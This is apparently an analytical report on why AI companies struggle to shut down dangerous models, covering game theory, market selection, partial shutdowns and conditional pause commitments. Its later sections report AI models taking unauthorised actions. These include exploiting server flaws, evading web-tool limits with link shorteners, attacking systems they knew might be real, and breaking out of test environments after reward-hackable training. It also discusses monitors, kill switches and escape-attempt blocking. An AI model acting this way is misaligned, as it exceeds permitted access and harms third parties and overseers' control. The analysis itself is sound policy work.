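Two companies that stop their systems must decide again every day whether to stay stopped. This can make cooperation possible even in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each promises to stay stopped as long as the other does, and to restart permanently if the other restarts. In the dilemma example, a company that restarts gains 2 in the first period, then loses 4 in every later period because its rival is running too. Restarting brings no net gain if each period counts for at least a third as much as the one before. If the rival takes two periods to notice, each period must count for at least 58% as much.

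In a prisoner's dilemma, a joint shutdown may collapse if both companies know when it will end. In the last period, neither has any future cooperation to lose, so both run their systems. Each can foresee this, so neither has a reason to stay stopped in the period before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. In an assurance game, the shutdown need not collapse, because a company that expects its rival to stay stopped prefers to stay stopped too, even in the last period.

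A race to build more powerful AI is harder to treat as a repeated game, since one side might win it outright. Abraham and colleagues model this by giving each round a fixed chance that one country succeeds and the game ends. Cooperation is easier when that chance is low and when cautious development brings good returns in the meantime. Repeated play is therefore more likely to sustain agreements about ordinary deployed products than a pause just before a decisive breakthrough.

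The order of decisions also matters. If an operator in the assurance example stops first and its rival can see this, the rival gets 0 by stopping and −2 by running, so it stops too. In the dilemma example, the rival gets 2 by running, so it keeps running.

### More than two operators

Stopping usually gets harder as the number of operators grows. Dasdan draws on work by Thomas Schelling to explain one reason. If each system does a fixed total amount of harm, each operator bears a smaller share of it when there are more operators. Suppose each system does harm of 16, divided equally among the operators, with the other values as in the assurance example. With two operators, each bears 8 and would stop if the other did, but with four, each bears 4 and would keep running even if all the others stopped. This reasoning doesn't apply to a catastrophe that would strike every operator in full.

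More rivals also make it less likely that everyone will stop. When one running system can do all the damage, the operator in the assurance example needs to be 83% sure that every rival will stop. If it has five rivals that decide independently, and each is 90% likely to stop, the chance that all five do is 59%. To reach 83%, each would have to be about 96% likely to stop. If an open-weight model has the same fault, the chance that everyone stops is practically zero, because some of its users will keep running their copies. The operator would then have reason to stop only if its own system added enough harm to outweigh what it would lose by stopping.

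## Checking whether operators willing to shut down survive competition

Competition could leave a market dominated by operators that never switch off a dangerous system, even if none of them decided to be reckless. Suppose some companies withdraw a model at the first sign of danger while others wait for proof, because their founders had different temperaments. The companies that stop readily lose some customers each time. With less revenue, they raise money on worse terms and struggle to keep their best staff, while their rivals grow. Eventually most AI users are customers of companies that don't stop. This is called selection, because competition changes which operators remain rather than what any of them wants.

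### From firms to AI systems

In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, Alchian (1950) argued that economists can predict how an industry will change without assuming that managers know how to maximise profits, because only profitable companies survive, whatever their managers intended. In one illustration, thousands of travellers leave Chicago on roads chosen at random, and only one road has petrol stations. Soon the only people still moving are on that road, although none of them knew about the petrol.

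Under Alchian's standard for survival, a company needs only to make some profit, not the highest possible profit, and to do better than its actual competitors. A cautious AI company could therefore lose money every time it withdrew a system and still survive if its products were good or its rivals were badly run.

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) applies evolutionary reasoning to AI systems themselves. Natural selection needs variation (individuals differ), retention (later versions resemble earlier ones) and differential fitness (some kinds spread faster than others). None of these depends on biology. AI systems differ, developers base new ones on old ones, and customers adopt some more than others.

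The traits that spread among AI systems may not be good for people. Hendrycks compares a system that is easy to deactivate with one tightly integrated into an organisation's daily work. The organisation is more likely to switch off the first, so after many such decisions the systems still running are the hardest to stop. The US government's removal of Claude in 2026 is consistent with this, since some civilian agencies took days to remove it and the Pentagon took about seven months.

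Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend the argument to the whole economy. They expect companies that keep strict human oversight to fall behind those that let AI decide, and eventually to lose their place to them. An operator's customers would face the same pressure. For example, a bank that suspends its lending software whenever staff cannot explain a decision would have to compete with banks that leave theirs running. Regulation could relieve the pressure, but Kulveit and colleagues fear that companies would use their growing wealth to influence the state. *Why do we need social singularity?*, a 2026 critique, points out that such gradual scenarios assume uninterrupted technical progress. If progress stalled, a company that had switched off its AI might have time to catch up.

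### How quickly a cautious operator loses its share

Suppose a cautious operator has half the market and its rivals never stop. If each withdrawal sends a fraction c of its customers to rivals for good, its share after n withdrawals is:

share = 50% × (1 − c)^n

| Customers lost in each withdrawal | Share after 1 withdrawal | After 5 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 49.5% | 47.5% | 45% |
| 5% | 47.5% | 39% | 30% |
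| 20% | 40% | 16% | 5% |

The suspension of Fable 5 did not visibly reduce the proportion of US businesses paying Anthropic, so a short withdrawal with a good fallback model may belong nearer the top of the table than the bottom. A company that withdrew one model a year would also need a decade to reach ten withdrawals, and the market would probably change for other reasons long before then.

The formula assumes that the operator never wins customers from its rivals. Suppose instead that it attracts 5% of their customers between withdrawals. If it loses 5% of its own customers each time it withdraws, it keeps about half the market indefinitely. If it loses 20%, it has about 23% of the market after ten withdrawals and levels off near 21%. To hold half the market despite losing 20% each time, it would have to attract about 17% of its rivals' customers after every withdrawal.

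An operator can also lose market share while its business grows. If the market grows tenfold while the operator's share falls from 50% to 30%, it ends up with six times as many customers. No operator has gone bankrupt, but 70% of customers now depend on operators that don't shut down their systems.

### An evolutionary model of an AI race

In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) simulate 100 developers. Each always takes safety precautions, always skips them, or starts safely and then copies its rival's last move. Developers meet in pairs and race through a fixed number of rounds towards a prize. Precautions cost money and take time, so a developer that skips them moves s times as fast, but it has a probability p of a setback that wipes out its own winnings, and it earns nothing in any round when it is caught. Developers occasionally copy others that are doing better,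 so successful strategies spread without anyone working out a best reply.

In the model, unsafe developers skip precautions while building new AI. It doesn't cover refusing to switch a system off, but an operator that refuses to withdraw a suspect AI system makes a similar trade-off, growing faster at the risk of a disaster.

When the prize is much larger than what developers earn along the way, they would all do better with precautions if:

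p > 1 − 1/s

But safe strategies win out only if:

p > 1 − 1/(3s)

If skipping precautions makes development 1.5 times as fast, taking them is better for developers as a group once the risk of a setback is above 33%, but the practice spreads only when that risk is above 78%.

A simplified example shows where the gap comes from. Ignoring the smaller earnings, suppose the prize is worth 100 per round to a safe developer that wins it alone. Two safe developers get 50 each. A developer that skips precautions finishes 1.5 times as fast but has a 60% risk of losing its winnings, so its average payoff is multiplied by 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6.

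| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is safe | 50 | 0 |
| Developer is unsafe | 60 | 30 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. At a risk of 70%, the payoffs in the bottom row fall to 45 and 22.5, which makes it an assurance game. Unsafe development still spreads, because if half the population is safe, a safe developer averages 25 and an unsafe one about 34. Safe developers average more only when the risk exceeds 78%.

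The result changes when the prize is so distant that regular earnings matter more. In that case, with a 60% risk, safe developers and those that copy their rivals do better than developers that always skip precautions. A company that sells monthly subscriptions seems closer to this case. But AI companies may believe they are racing for a single large prize. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic claims in its prospectus that it will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.

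### Whether the market has punished caution

Anthropic's growth is hard to reconcile with a simple version of the selection argument. Former OpenAI researchers founded the company in 2021 with AI safety as its focus, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (2026) notes. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about 12 times that of a year earlier. In April it passed OpenAI in business customers for the first time, according to Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO*.

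A reputation for caution may even have helped. An analyst quoted in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* argues that when AI agents fail, their maker can face lawsuits and tighter regulation and lose the trust of business customers. A business that gives an agent access to its accounts and software has good reason to pay more for one it trusts.

However, this growth shows only that customers will buy from a company known for caution, not that they would stay with one that repeatedly withdrew its models, which Anthropic has not done. Mowshowitz also reads the prospectus as ruling out slowing frontier development unilaterally, so investors were not being asked to back a company that would do so.

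Price and quality make the effect of caution harder to isolate. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. The effect of caution on investors is no easier to isolate. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' interests against a public mission. *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (Axios, 2026) suggested that this could lead some investors to discount its shares, but nobody knows what an otherwise identical company without that mission would be worth.

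In September 2026, the two leading companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, seemed to swap roles, with OpenAI becoming the more cautious one. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* reports that OpenAI warned that safeguards on its new Astra model might mistake legitimate work for misuse and slow or stop it. OpenAI also limited Astra's strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers at first. Anthropic, whose customers had complained about refusals, advertised updated models with 85% fewer interventions on medical and biological questions and, for some users, roughly 60% fewer per session on cybersecurity.

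Fewer interventions need not mean less safety, because a more accurate filter can allow legitimate requests and still catch dangerous ones. The announcements also concern safeguards that customers notice every day on models that stayed on sale, whereas a withdrawal is rare. But they suggest that complaints can push a company known for caution to interrupt customers less. They also raise a problem for the selection argument, which requires differences in caution between companies to last. If companies can become more or less cautious within months, they have little time to gain or lose business because of it.

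### Accidents as selection against reckless operators

An operator that ignores warning signs may eventually have an accident that drives away its customers or bankrupts it. Ignoring them hurts its chances of survival overall only if such accidents happen often enough to offset its faster growth.

Suppose a reckless operator and a cautious one start at the same size. The reckless one grows 10% a year faster but has a 5% chance each year of an accident that closes it. After ten years, it has a 60% chance of still being in business, and if it is, it will be 2.6 times as large as the cautious operator. Even counting the chance of closure, its expected size is larger than the cautious operator's. Accidents would outweigh the faster growth only if the annual risk were above about 9%.

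If ten reckless operators start with these odds, about six will still be in business after a decade, with good growth and clean records. Investors may mistake their luck for competence, and rivals may copy them. Alchian made a similar point with an example from the mathematician Émile Borel. If a million pairs of Parisians tossed coins every second of an eight-hour day, each pair stopping once the two players were level again, about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years. A long run of success is therefore weak evidence of skill unless we know how many started.

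Accidents select against recklessness only if the harm falls on the operator that caused it. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) suggests that many of the worst risks of advanced AI may fall first on its developers and their users, unlike nuclear weapons, which rarely harm their owners by accident. That seems plausible for an agent that deletes customers' files, but less so for a model that helps a criminal attack a hospital, because the victims may have no connection to the operator and investigators may never learn which model the criminal used. A public accident can also hurt cautious companies if customers lose trust in AI generally or a government restricts every provider.

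Other developers also have to survive the accident and gain from it. In the race model, a safe developer gets no prize when its unsafe rival has a setback. If the prize instead went to whichever developer avoided a setback, safety would start to spread at almost the same level of risk at which it becomes better for the developers as a group. In the simplified calculation, with the same 1.5 speed advantage, those thresholds would be about 59% and 58%.

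That correction is useless if the accident destroys the market along with the operator. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, note that people cannot learn from an existential catastrophe, one from which humanity never recovers. Small accidents could teach operators to be careful, but only if they happen before the catastrophe and have similar causes.

### Telling selection from strategic choice

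The number of careful operators can fall because operators change their minds, so a fall alone does not show selection. The Price equation, which Hendrycks cites as the central equation for the evolution of traits, splits any change in a trait's average in a population into a part due to some members growing faster than others, which is selection, and a part due to members changing.

Suppose four companies have 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the market, and only the two largest are willing to withdraw a dangerous model. Willing companies then hold 70% of the market. A year later, the largest has lost 10 points to the two smallest, and the second-largest has kept its 30% but dropped its policy, so willing companies hold only 30%. Of the 40-point fall, 10 points come from selection, because a willing company lost market share, and 30 come from the change of policy. Anthropic's decision to drop its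 commitment to pause would count as a change of policy, because the company was still in business.

In one experiment, people seemed to respond quickly to a rival even though no company could go out of business during the game. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had 338 people play companies in a two-player race, with a maximum setback risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. When the players were level and a participant had just played safe, the odds that the participant's next choice would be unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just made an unsafe choice. Participants who had fallen behind were also more likely to choose unsafe development. The researchers had not planned these analyses in advance, and the results do not prove that one move caused the next.

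Participants often took the unsafe option even at the highest risk. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reports that an evolutionary model of the game with strong selection predicts unsafe play 99.2%, 98.0% and 1.9% of the time at the three levels of risk. The paper cautions that such figures describe which strategies spread, not what an individual will choose.

Asking managers would not show whether operators willing to shut down survive competition. In another of Alchian's examples, wages rise and every manager truthfully says that their company has not changed its workforce. Companies that use less labour have lower costs and are more likely to survive, so the average company still ends up using less labour. Similarly, every AI executive could honestly deny having become less cautious while customers moved to the least cautious company.

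A better test would record each operator's withdrawal policy at the start, then track its customer numbers after each withdrawal against those of rivals with similar price and quality. If customers kept moving to operators that had not withdrawn their systems, and policies stayed the same, that would be selection. If market shares barely moved but operators loosened their policies soon after a rival did, that would be strategic choice. The test could miss operators that loosen their policies early because they expect to lose customers, since the expected loss would never occur.

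The answer affects which remedies could work. If operators keep their systems running in response to one another, they may stop if each receives a believable promise that the others will too. If competition drives out the operators willing to shut down, a promise by the cautious operators alone does little, because those that keep it go on losing customers to those that never made it.

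## Choosing a partial shutdown that costs less

A company can reduce its competitive penalty without help from rivals by switching off only part of a system. If it blocks one dangerous kind of request and keeps answering the rest, most customers have no reason to leave. But a partial shutdown protects people only if the part switched off contains the fault, and the company may have to act before it knows what the fault is.

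### The options from smallest to largest

An early framework for these choices, the guide by O'Brien and colleagues, lists "deployment corrections" that range from limits on who can use a model, how often and for what, to a full shutdown. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) describes them as a spectrum and notes that a company can combine them. The table lists the main options roughly in order of size and adds a halt to the company's own use of the model.

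| Step | Risk it removes | Service that remains | Time to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block a class of requests | Misuse of that kind | Everything else | Minutes to hours |
| Send those requests to a fallback model | Misuse that needs the stronger model's abilities | Everything, with weaker answers in that class | Minutes to hours |
| Remove tools or internet access | Direct harm to outside systems | Written answers and work in a sealed environment | Hours |
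| Limit speed or volume | Large-scale misuse, but not a single harmful answer | All functions, more slowly | Minutes |
| Restrict users | Misuse by people the company has not vetted | Full service for approved users | Hours, or days if users need vetting |
| Stop internal use | Harm to the company's own systems and research | Full service for customers | Hours |
| Return to an earlier version | Faults that arrived after that version | The whole service, with older abilities | About a day |
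| Withdraw the model | All harm from copies the company runs | The company's other models | A day or more |

These times are rough estimates for the technical change alone. The company also has to establish that reversing the step is safe, which can take much longer. In one of O'Brien and colleagues' hypothetical cases, a company raises its hourly limit on customers' prompts, which makes long-running AI agents practical. Some customers use the agents to destabilise a small country's government. The company restores the old limit for everyone except safety-critical customers such as emergency services, and needs several months to identify the culprits before it can raise the limit again.

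### Matching the step to the fault

It is sensible to take the smallest step that covers the suspected fault. In the case above, the higher limit had created the danger, so restoring the old one was enough. In another of O'Brien and colleagues' cases, attackers use a leaked model to write prompts that defeat a second company's filters. The second company considers limiting its model to approved customers, but realises that the attackers could hack into those customers' accounts, so it withdraws the model completely.

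In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o flatter ChatGPT's users and encourage their anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company finished releasing the update on a Friday and had recognised the problem by Sunday. That night it quickly reduced the flattery by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version for ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users, which took about 24 hours.

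The rollback was a good match because the fault had arrived with a single update. Customers lost a version they had used for less than a week and got back one they already knew, so the competitive penalty was probably close to zero. (The removal of GPT-4o that angered users came later, in August.)

### The conditions of Fable 5's return

Anthropic used a fallback model for some requests even before the government's order took Fable 5 offline in June 2026. From launch, it sent questions about cybersecurity and biology to Claude Opus 4.8, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026). At first, users could not tell whether another safeguard, for requests about building advanced language models, had affected an answer. WinBuzzer (2026) reported that Anthropic apologised two days after launch and said users would now see when a request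 went to Opus.

When Fable 5 returned in July, it had a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks for dangerous requests and answers. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier blocks over 99% of attempts to use the technique Amazon's researchers had found. When it blocks a request, Fable 5 notifies the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8.

This removes only the risk from abilities that Fable 5 has and Opus lacks. Anthropic's own tests found that Opus 4.8 could identify the same software flaws that Fable 5 identified in Amazon's report. If so, the new block did little to reduce the danger from that technique and may have mattered more for reassuring the government.

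The classifier also flagged more harmless coding and debugging requests. Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably safe so that fewer dangerous ones get through. Suppose 100 of every million coding requests are dangerous, and a filter blocks 99% of those but also 2% of the harmless ones. It would block 99 dangerous requests and about 20,000 harmless ones. These figures are invented, but any filter for a rare danger has this problem.

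Within days of Fable 5's return, some users complained that it had got worse, with basic biology questions blocked and more limits on coding. Others objected to a cap on use. Subscribers could spend up to half their weekly allowance on Fable 5 until 7 July, and after that had to buy credits. Anthropic gave no safety reason for the cap, so the complaints may not all be about the safeguards and are an imperfect measure of the burden those safeguards put on users. Anthropic said it would refine the classifier, and later began sending blocked biology requests to Opus 5, a newer model. A better fallback makes each false alarm less disruptive for the user, provided the fallback lacks the dangerous ability.

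### Cutting off agents

An agent that can browse the web or run programs can do harm even when nobody misuses it. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed that Claude had submitted a sensitive form on a real website and exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. Anthropic found minimal real-world impact. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reported that the company cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

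Customers lost nothing when Anthropic cut its evaluations off from the live web, so there was almost no competitive penalty, but Anthropic could no longer test how its models behave there. A narrower restriction might have failed, because in some of the cases Anthropic described, Claude had used link-shortening services to get around limits in its web-fetching tool. The cutoff did not cover ordinary internal work, where some of the unintended actions had happened.

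Software companies now sell "kill switches" to businesses that run agents. In November 2025, for example, Microsoft announced Agent 365, a tool for businesses to list their agents, control what they can access and quarantine any that their IT staff have not approved. A kill switch typically cancels the agent's credentials, the digital keys that let it into email, databases and other software. It can also block the agent's requests to other systems or end the program that runs it. These measures operate outside the model, so they work even if the agent ignores an instruction to stop.

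These switches may not stop an agent immediately, because some systems issue access passes that stay valid for about an hour even if the agent loses its credentials in the meantime. They also can't undo payments the agent has already made, and they may miss agents that nobody put on the list. Each business controls only its own agents and bears its own penalty for stopping them. If one bank switches off its lending agents, every other bank's agents keep running, even if they all use the same faulty model. Only the model's developer, or a cloud company that hosts it, can stop them all at once.

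Developers have built similar controls for themselves. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's new monitoring tools aim to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and pause the model automatically if staff cannot resolve the alert in that time. Anthropic's system blocks a suspected escape attempt before the model can carry it out. A 30-minute delay could matter a great deal. O'Brien and colleagues cite the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $440 million in under an hour in 2012 because of a software fault. If it lost the money at a steady rate, more than half was gone within 30 minutes.

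### When the model itself may be misaligned

Most of the smaller steps depend on the company knowing which uses of a model are dangerous. That is a reasonable expectation when criminals misuse the model for one purpose, but a misaligned model may behave badly in any kind of work.

In several cybersecurity exercises, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems after an outside evaluator mistakenly left them connected to the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives a preliminary diagnosis of two faults: the models may have explained away evidence that the systems were real, and they were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. Filtering out hacking requests would not remove either fault, so a model that had them could still cause damage while managing a payroll or cleaning up a database.

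Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. The models lacked the usual safeguards, had been instructed to carry out cyberattacks in what they were told was a simulation, and never pursued any goal beyond the exercise. These facts support a narrow response in this case. But when researchers altered a transcript to make it clearer that the target systems were real, Mythos 5 still attacked them while acknowledging that it might do real harm.

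Returning to an earlier version might not help either. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) identifies one January 2026 incident involving an early version of Opus 4.6. Mythos 5, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5, took unauthorised actions in a separate test by the UK's AI Security Institute. The two faults seem to have appeared in different generations of Claude. A company that feared such a fault in Fable 5 could not assume that Opus 4.8 was safe, though this doesn't prove that Opus 4.8 has either fault.

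If a company replaces a faulty model with an earlier version, how far back it must go depends on when training introduced the fault. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real training tasks that rewarded cheating or made it possible. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems. Before that training, the model did not misbehave to the same degree. An earlier version could therefore be a good fallback, unless it was trained on the same tasks. In spring 2026, Anthropic found problems with more than 10% of the tasks it was then using, so it may be hard to tell which versions were not trained on flawed tasks.

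The best step can change with the diagnosis. Suppose a model earns $10 million a day, and its maker needs 30 days to investigate a fault. A filter would cost 2% of revenue, moving everyone to an older model would cost 20%, and withdrawing the model with no fallback would cost all of it. If the chosen step fails to cover the fault, the expected harm over the month is $1 billion. The percentages show how likely each step is to cover the fault, and the totals add the step's cost to the remaining harm.

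| Step | Cost of the step | If the fault looks like misuse | If the model looks misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | $6 million | 95%, total $56 million | 30%, total $706 million |
| Older model for everyone | $60 million | 98%, total $80 million | 60%, total $460 million |
| Full withdrawal | $300 million | 100%, total $300 million | 100%, total $300 million |

The filter is best for misuse and withdrawal is best for misalignment. But if the company would bear only a tenth of the harm, the totals for a misaligned model become $76 million, $100 million and $300 million. The filter would then cost the company the least, even though the company believed it would probably fail.

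### How a cheap step can replace a necessary one

A company can keep choosing filters over withdrawal indefinitely, because after each incident another filter costs far less and fixes the latest symptom. If the filters hide the symptoms without removing the cause, the company also stops seeing the evidence that would justify a larger step.

After the incidents of summer 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic slowed some releases and paused some training. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) observed that "neither is stopping". That alone does not show they were using small steps as an excuse. Anthropic suspended its cybersecurity evaluations until it had added monitoring and moved high-risk tests to better-protected environments, and it kept some risky training tasks on hold after most training had resumed. But these measures mostly concerned testing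 and training, and customers could use the released models throughout.

A company can avoid taking small steps indefinitely by setting a deadline when it takes the first one. For example, it could commit to withdrawing the model if it has not found the cause within two weeks. It could also specify in advance which findings would make it withdraw the model sooner, such as the same behaviour in an unrelated kind of work.

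In O'Brien and colleagues' invented case of a model that steals computing power, a partial shutdown leads to a full one. The company automatically cuts off most users once customers mark more than 3% of answers as unsatisfactory. Essential users stay connected, and the answers they receive help the security team recognise the problem, after which the team orders a full shutdown. The partial shutdown limits the damage during the investigation, but it leaves the most sensitive customers exposed to the fault for longest.

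### What a company must prepare

A fallback model is useful only if the company has tested it for the suspected fault. OpenAI said its tests before the GPT-4o update gave good results because none of them measured flattery. A company learns very little by checking its fallback with the same tests that missed the original fault. Customers also need to try the fallback in their own software, since an older model with a shorter input limit could reject requests that the newer one handled.

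The company also needs enough computing capacity to run the fallback for everyone. The withdrawn model's chips can handle much of the work, but engineers need time to load the older model onto them and check that the service is stable. To switch within minutes, a company has to keep some copies of the fallback running and some chips free, which costs money even when they aren't needed.

Contracts can make a switch expensive too. A promise of 99.9% availability allows only about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. O'Brien and colleagues recommend terms that explicitly allow a company to restrict or remove a model, and exceptions for safety emergencies so that the company doesn't feel pressure to bring back a dangerous one. They also recommend requiring backup plans from customers whose work could endanger people if the service stopped. A contract should state whether a weaker fallback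 counts as keeping the service available. Otherwise, the company may owe compensation even though its customers can keep working.

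## Making a company's promise to stop depend on its rivals

Some companies would switch off a suspect model, but only if their rivals did the same. Such a company can make a conditional commitment, which is a promise to stop if named rivals stop or a stated event occurs. If its rivals make matching promises and keep them, it avoids most of the competitive penalty. But a loosely worded promise can let a company sound cautious without ever having to stop.

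### What a usable promise contains

A usable promise has six parts. The table shows a promise drafted by a fictional company, whose main rivals are B and C, for a model it already sells. The right-hand column gives wording that would make each part useless.

| Part | Usable wording | Useless wording |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An outside tester finds that our model, B's and C's each attack a real computer system in at least 3 of 100 test runs | The models pose an unacceptable risk |
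| Rivals covered | B and C, which have signed the same promise | Other leading developers |
| Act promised | We stop serving the model to all customers at noon on the second day after the finding | We take appropriate action |
| Evidence accepted | Outside evaluators working inside B and C confirm each day that no customer requests reach their models | We are confident that our rivals have stopped |
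| Duration | 30 days, renewed while all three models stay off | As long as necessary |
| Rule for resuming | We restore the model once it passes the test twice, or two days after evaluators report that B or C is serving a model that has not passed | When circumstances allow |

The fixed hour prevents a deadlock in which each company has promised to stop only after seeing the others stop. The promise covers only a fault that all three models share. If the company's model alone fails the test, customers who leave will move to safer products, so the company has little excuse for making its withdrawal depend on rivals.

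If the model earns $10 million a day, a 30-day withdrawal could cost the company $300 million. If the trigger for withdrawal is an "unacceptable risk", the company's managers must decide what is acceptable, knowing how much money they could lose. By judging every risk acceptable, they could technically keep the promise without ever withdrawing anything.

Outside judges only partly solve this problem. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, criticises a scheme that requires companies to convince auditors a model is safe before deploying it. Nobody yet knows how to make a convincing case for a model capable enough to be dangerous, so the auditors would have to make judgements without a principled basis, under heavy pressure to let development continue. A count of failed test runs is harder to dispute, but it detects only the faults that the test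 measures.

Leaving a rival out of the promise can be just as damaging. In the invented example at the start, the developer lost $480 million in later sales if it stopped alone for three months, but only $60 million if both rivals stopped too. If a fourth company, D, could serve everyone's customers and the promise didn't cover it, the developer's later losses could return to $480 million even if B and C kept their word.

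However, a promise that depends on many rivals stopping may never take effect, so the company may do better to require only that most of them stop. If each of five rivals independently has an 80% chance of stopping, requiring any four instead of all five raises the chance that the promise takes effect from 33% to 74%, but the company must accept losing some customers to a fifth rival that keeps operating. A rival with an open-weight model can promise only to close its own service.

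### Clauses about rivals in company policies

OpenAI promised in its 2018 charter to "stop competing with and start assisting" another "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" if it came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that outperforms people at most work) before OpenAI did. Under the charter, a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

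Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, objects that OpenAI's charter does not say what counts as such a project or as close to AGI. The charter leaves these details to later agreements, so OpenAI could decide that no rival qualifies. The clause also concerns a race to develop AGI, so it would not require OpenAI to withdraw a product.

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, that lets it relax its own requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

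This clause applies directly to deployed models. It makes sense if the rival's system can already do all the damage, because OpenAI's stricter safeguards would then prevent little harm. But if every company adopted the same clause and company C released a model with weak filters, company B could relax its own filters to slightly above C's level, and company A could then cite B to relax its own. Each company would have followed its policy, and every customer would have weaker protection than before. The test of overall risk should prevent this, but each company would apply that test to itself.

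Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause training more powerful models if its safeguards could not keep up with the models' abilities, whatever its rivals did. A note in the 2024 version allowed it to lower its requirements if a rival passed the same danger threshold without equivalent protection. In February 2026, Anthropic removed the commitment to pause.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that stopping the company's training while competitors went ahead would help nobody. Anthropic also argued that if careful developers paused, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It added that tests for dangerous abilities often gave unclear results and that governments had been slow to act. It replaced the commitment with a promise to publish safety goals and regular risk reports.

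Anthropic retained a narrower promise to delay development if it considers itself the leader in the race and believes the risk of catastrophe is significant. A leader can delay because it has time to spare. But if two companies adopt this rule and each thinks the other is ahead, neither has to delay.

### What the statements of 2026 require

Anthropic said in June that it expected to join a verified pause in development, which is a weaker commitment than a promise. Felstead quotes its conditions: several well-resourced laboratories in several countries would have to stop on the same terms, and each would have to check that the others had stopped. Anthropic acknowledged that a credible pause must also specify what starts it, what ends it and who settles disputes, but it did not specify these itself.

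Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI were among those who signed the staff petition *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026). It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" needed to control the pace of automated AI development. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios. The petition does not commit the signatories, their employers or the government to any slowdown. One signatory, John Schulman of Thinking Machines, wrote that he would like laboratories to start designing such tools voluntarily, before the government gets involved.

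In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed a plan with three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei added that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". The evaluators could still help with a later promise to stop by supplying the evidence that rivals need.

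Altman and Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX, both responded favourably, but their approval did not bind either company. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) questioned whether the industry should regulate itself at all, and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. A slowdown that held every company to the same pace would tend to preserve that lead. According to Amodei, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed later that month, advocated steps similar to Anthropic's across the industry.

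On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much more capable model to help build its successors. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. The wait limits how Anthropic's own researchers use a new model, but does not require the company to withdraw anything from customers.

Lifland (2026) estimates in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that the 14-day wait, if kept up throughout the period of rapid automation, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. The proposed 60 to 90 days would delay it by about two months. Delaying one large training run by six weeks while other research continued would delay dangerous abilities by only two or three days. These are median results from an uncertain model, but they suggest that the length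 of a pause is a poor guide to how much it slows progress.

Amodei also wrote that pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", though Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. That promise does not depend on rivals, but only a change in the company's own belief would trigger it.

On 6 December, Amodei said the US industry should pause development only as part of a global pause that included China. AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026) reports that he called the chances of China joining "very low" but added "we should try". He thought a global pause could give researchers at least an extra year or two to work on safety. He thought it more realistic for democracies to constrain China through export and security controls, and for China to limit its own development because AI threatened the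 Communist Party.

Those controls may make it harder to get China to participate. The September essay asked Washington not to sell powerful chips or chip-making equipment to China. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry attacked the essay. A state is unlikely to accept a company's offer to stop together if that company is also asking for measures to hold the state back. Any agreement would have to come from governments, through a treaty or some looser arrangement.

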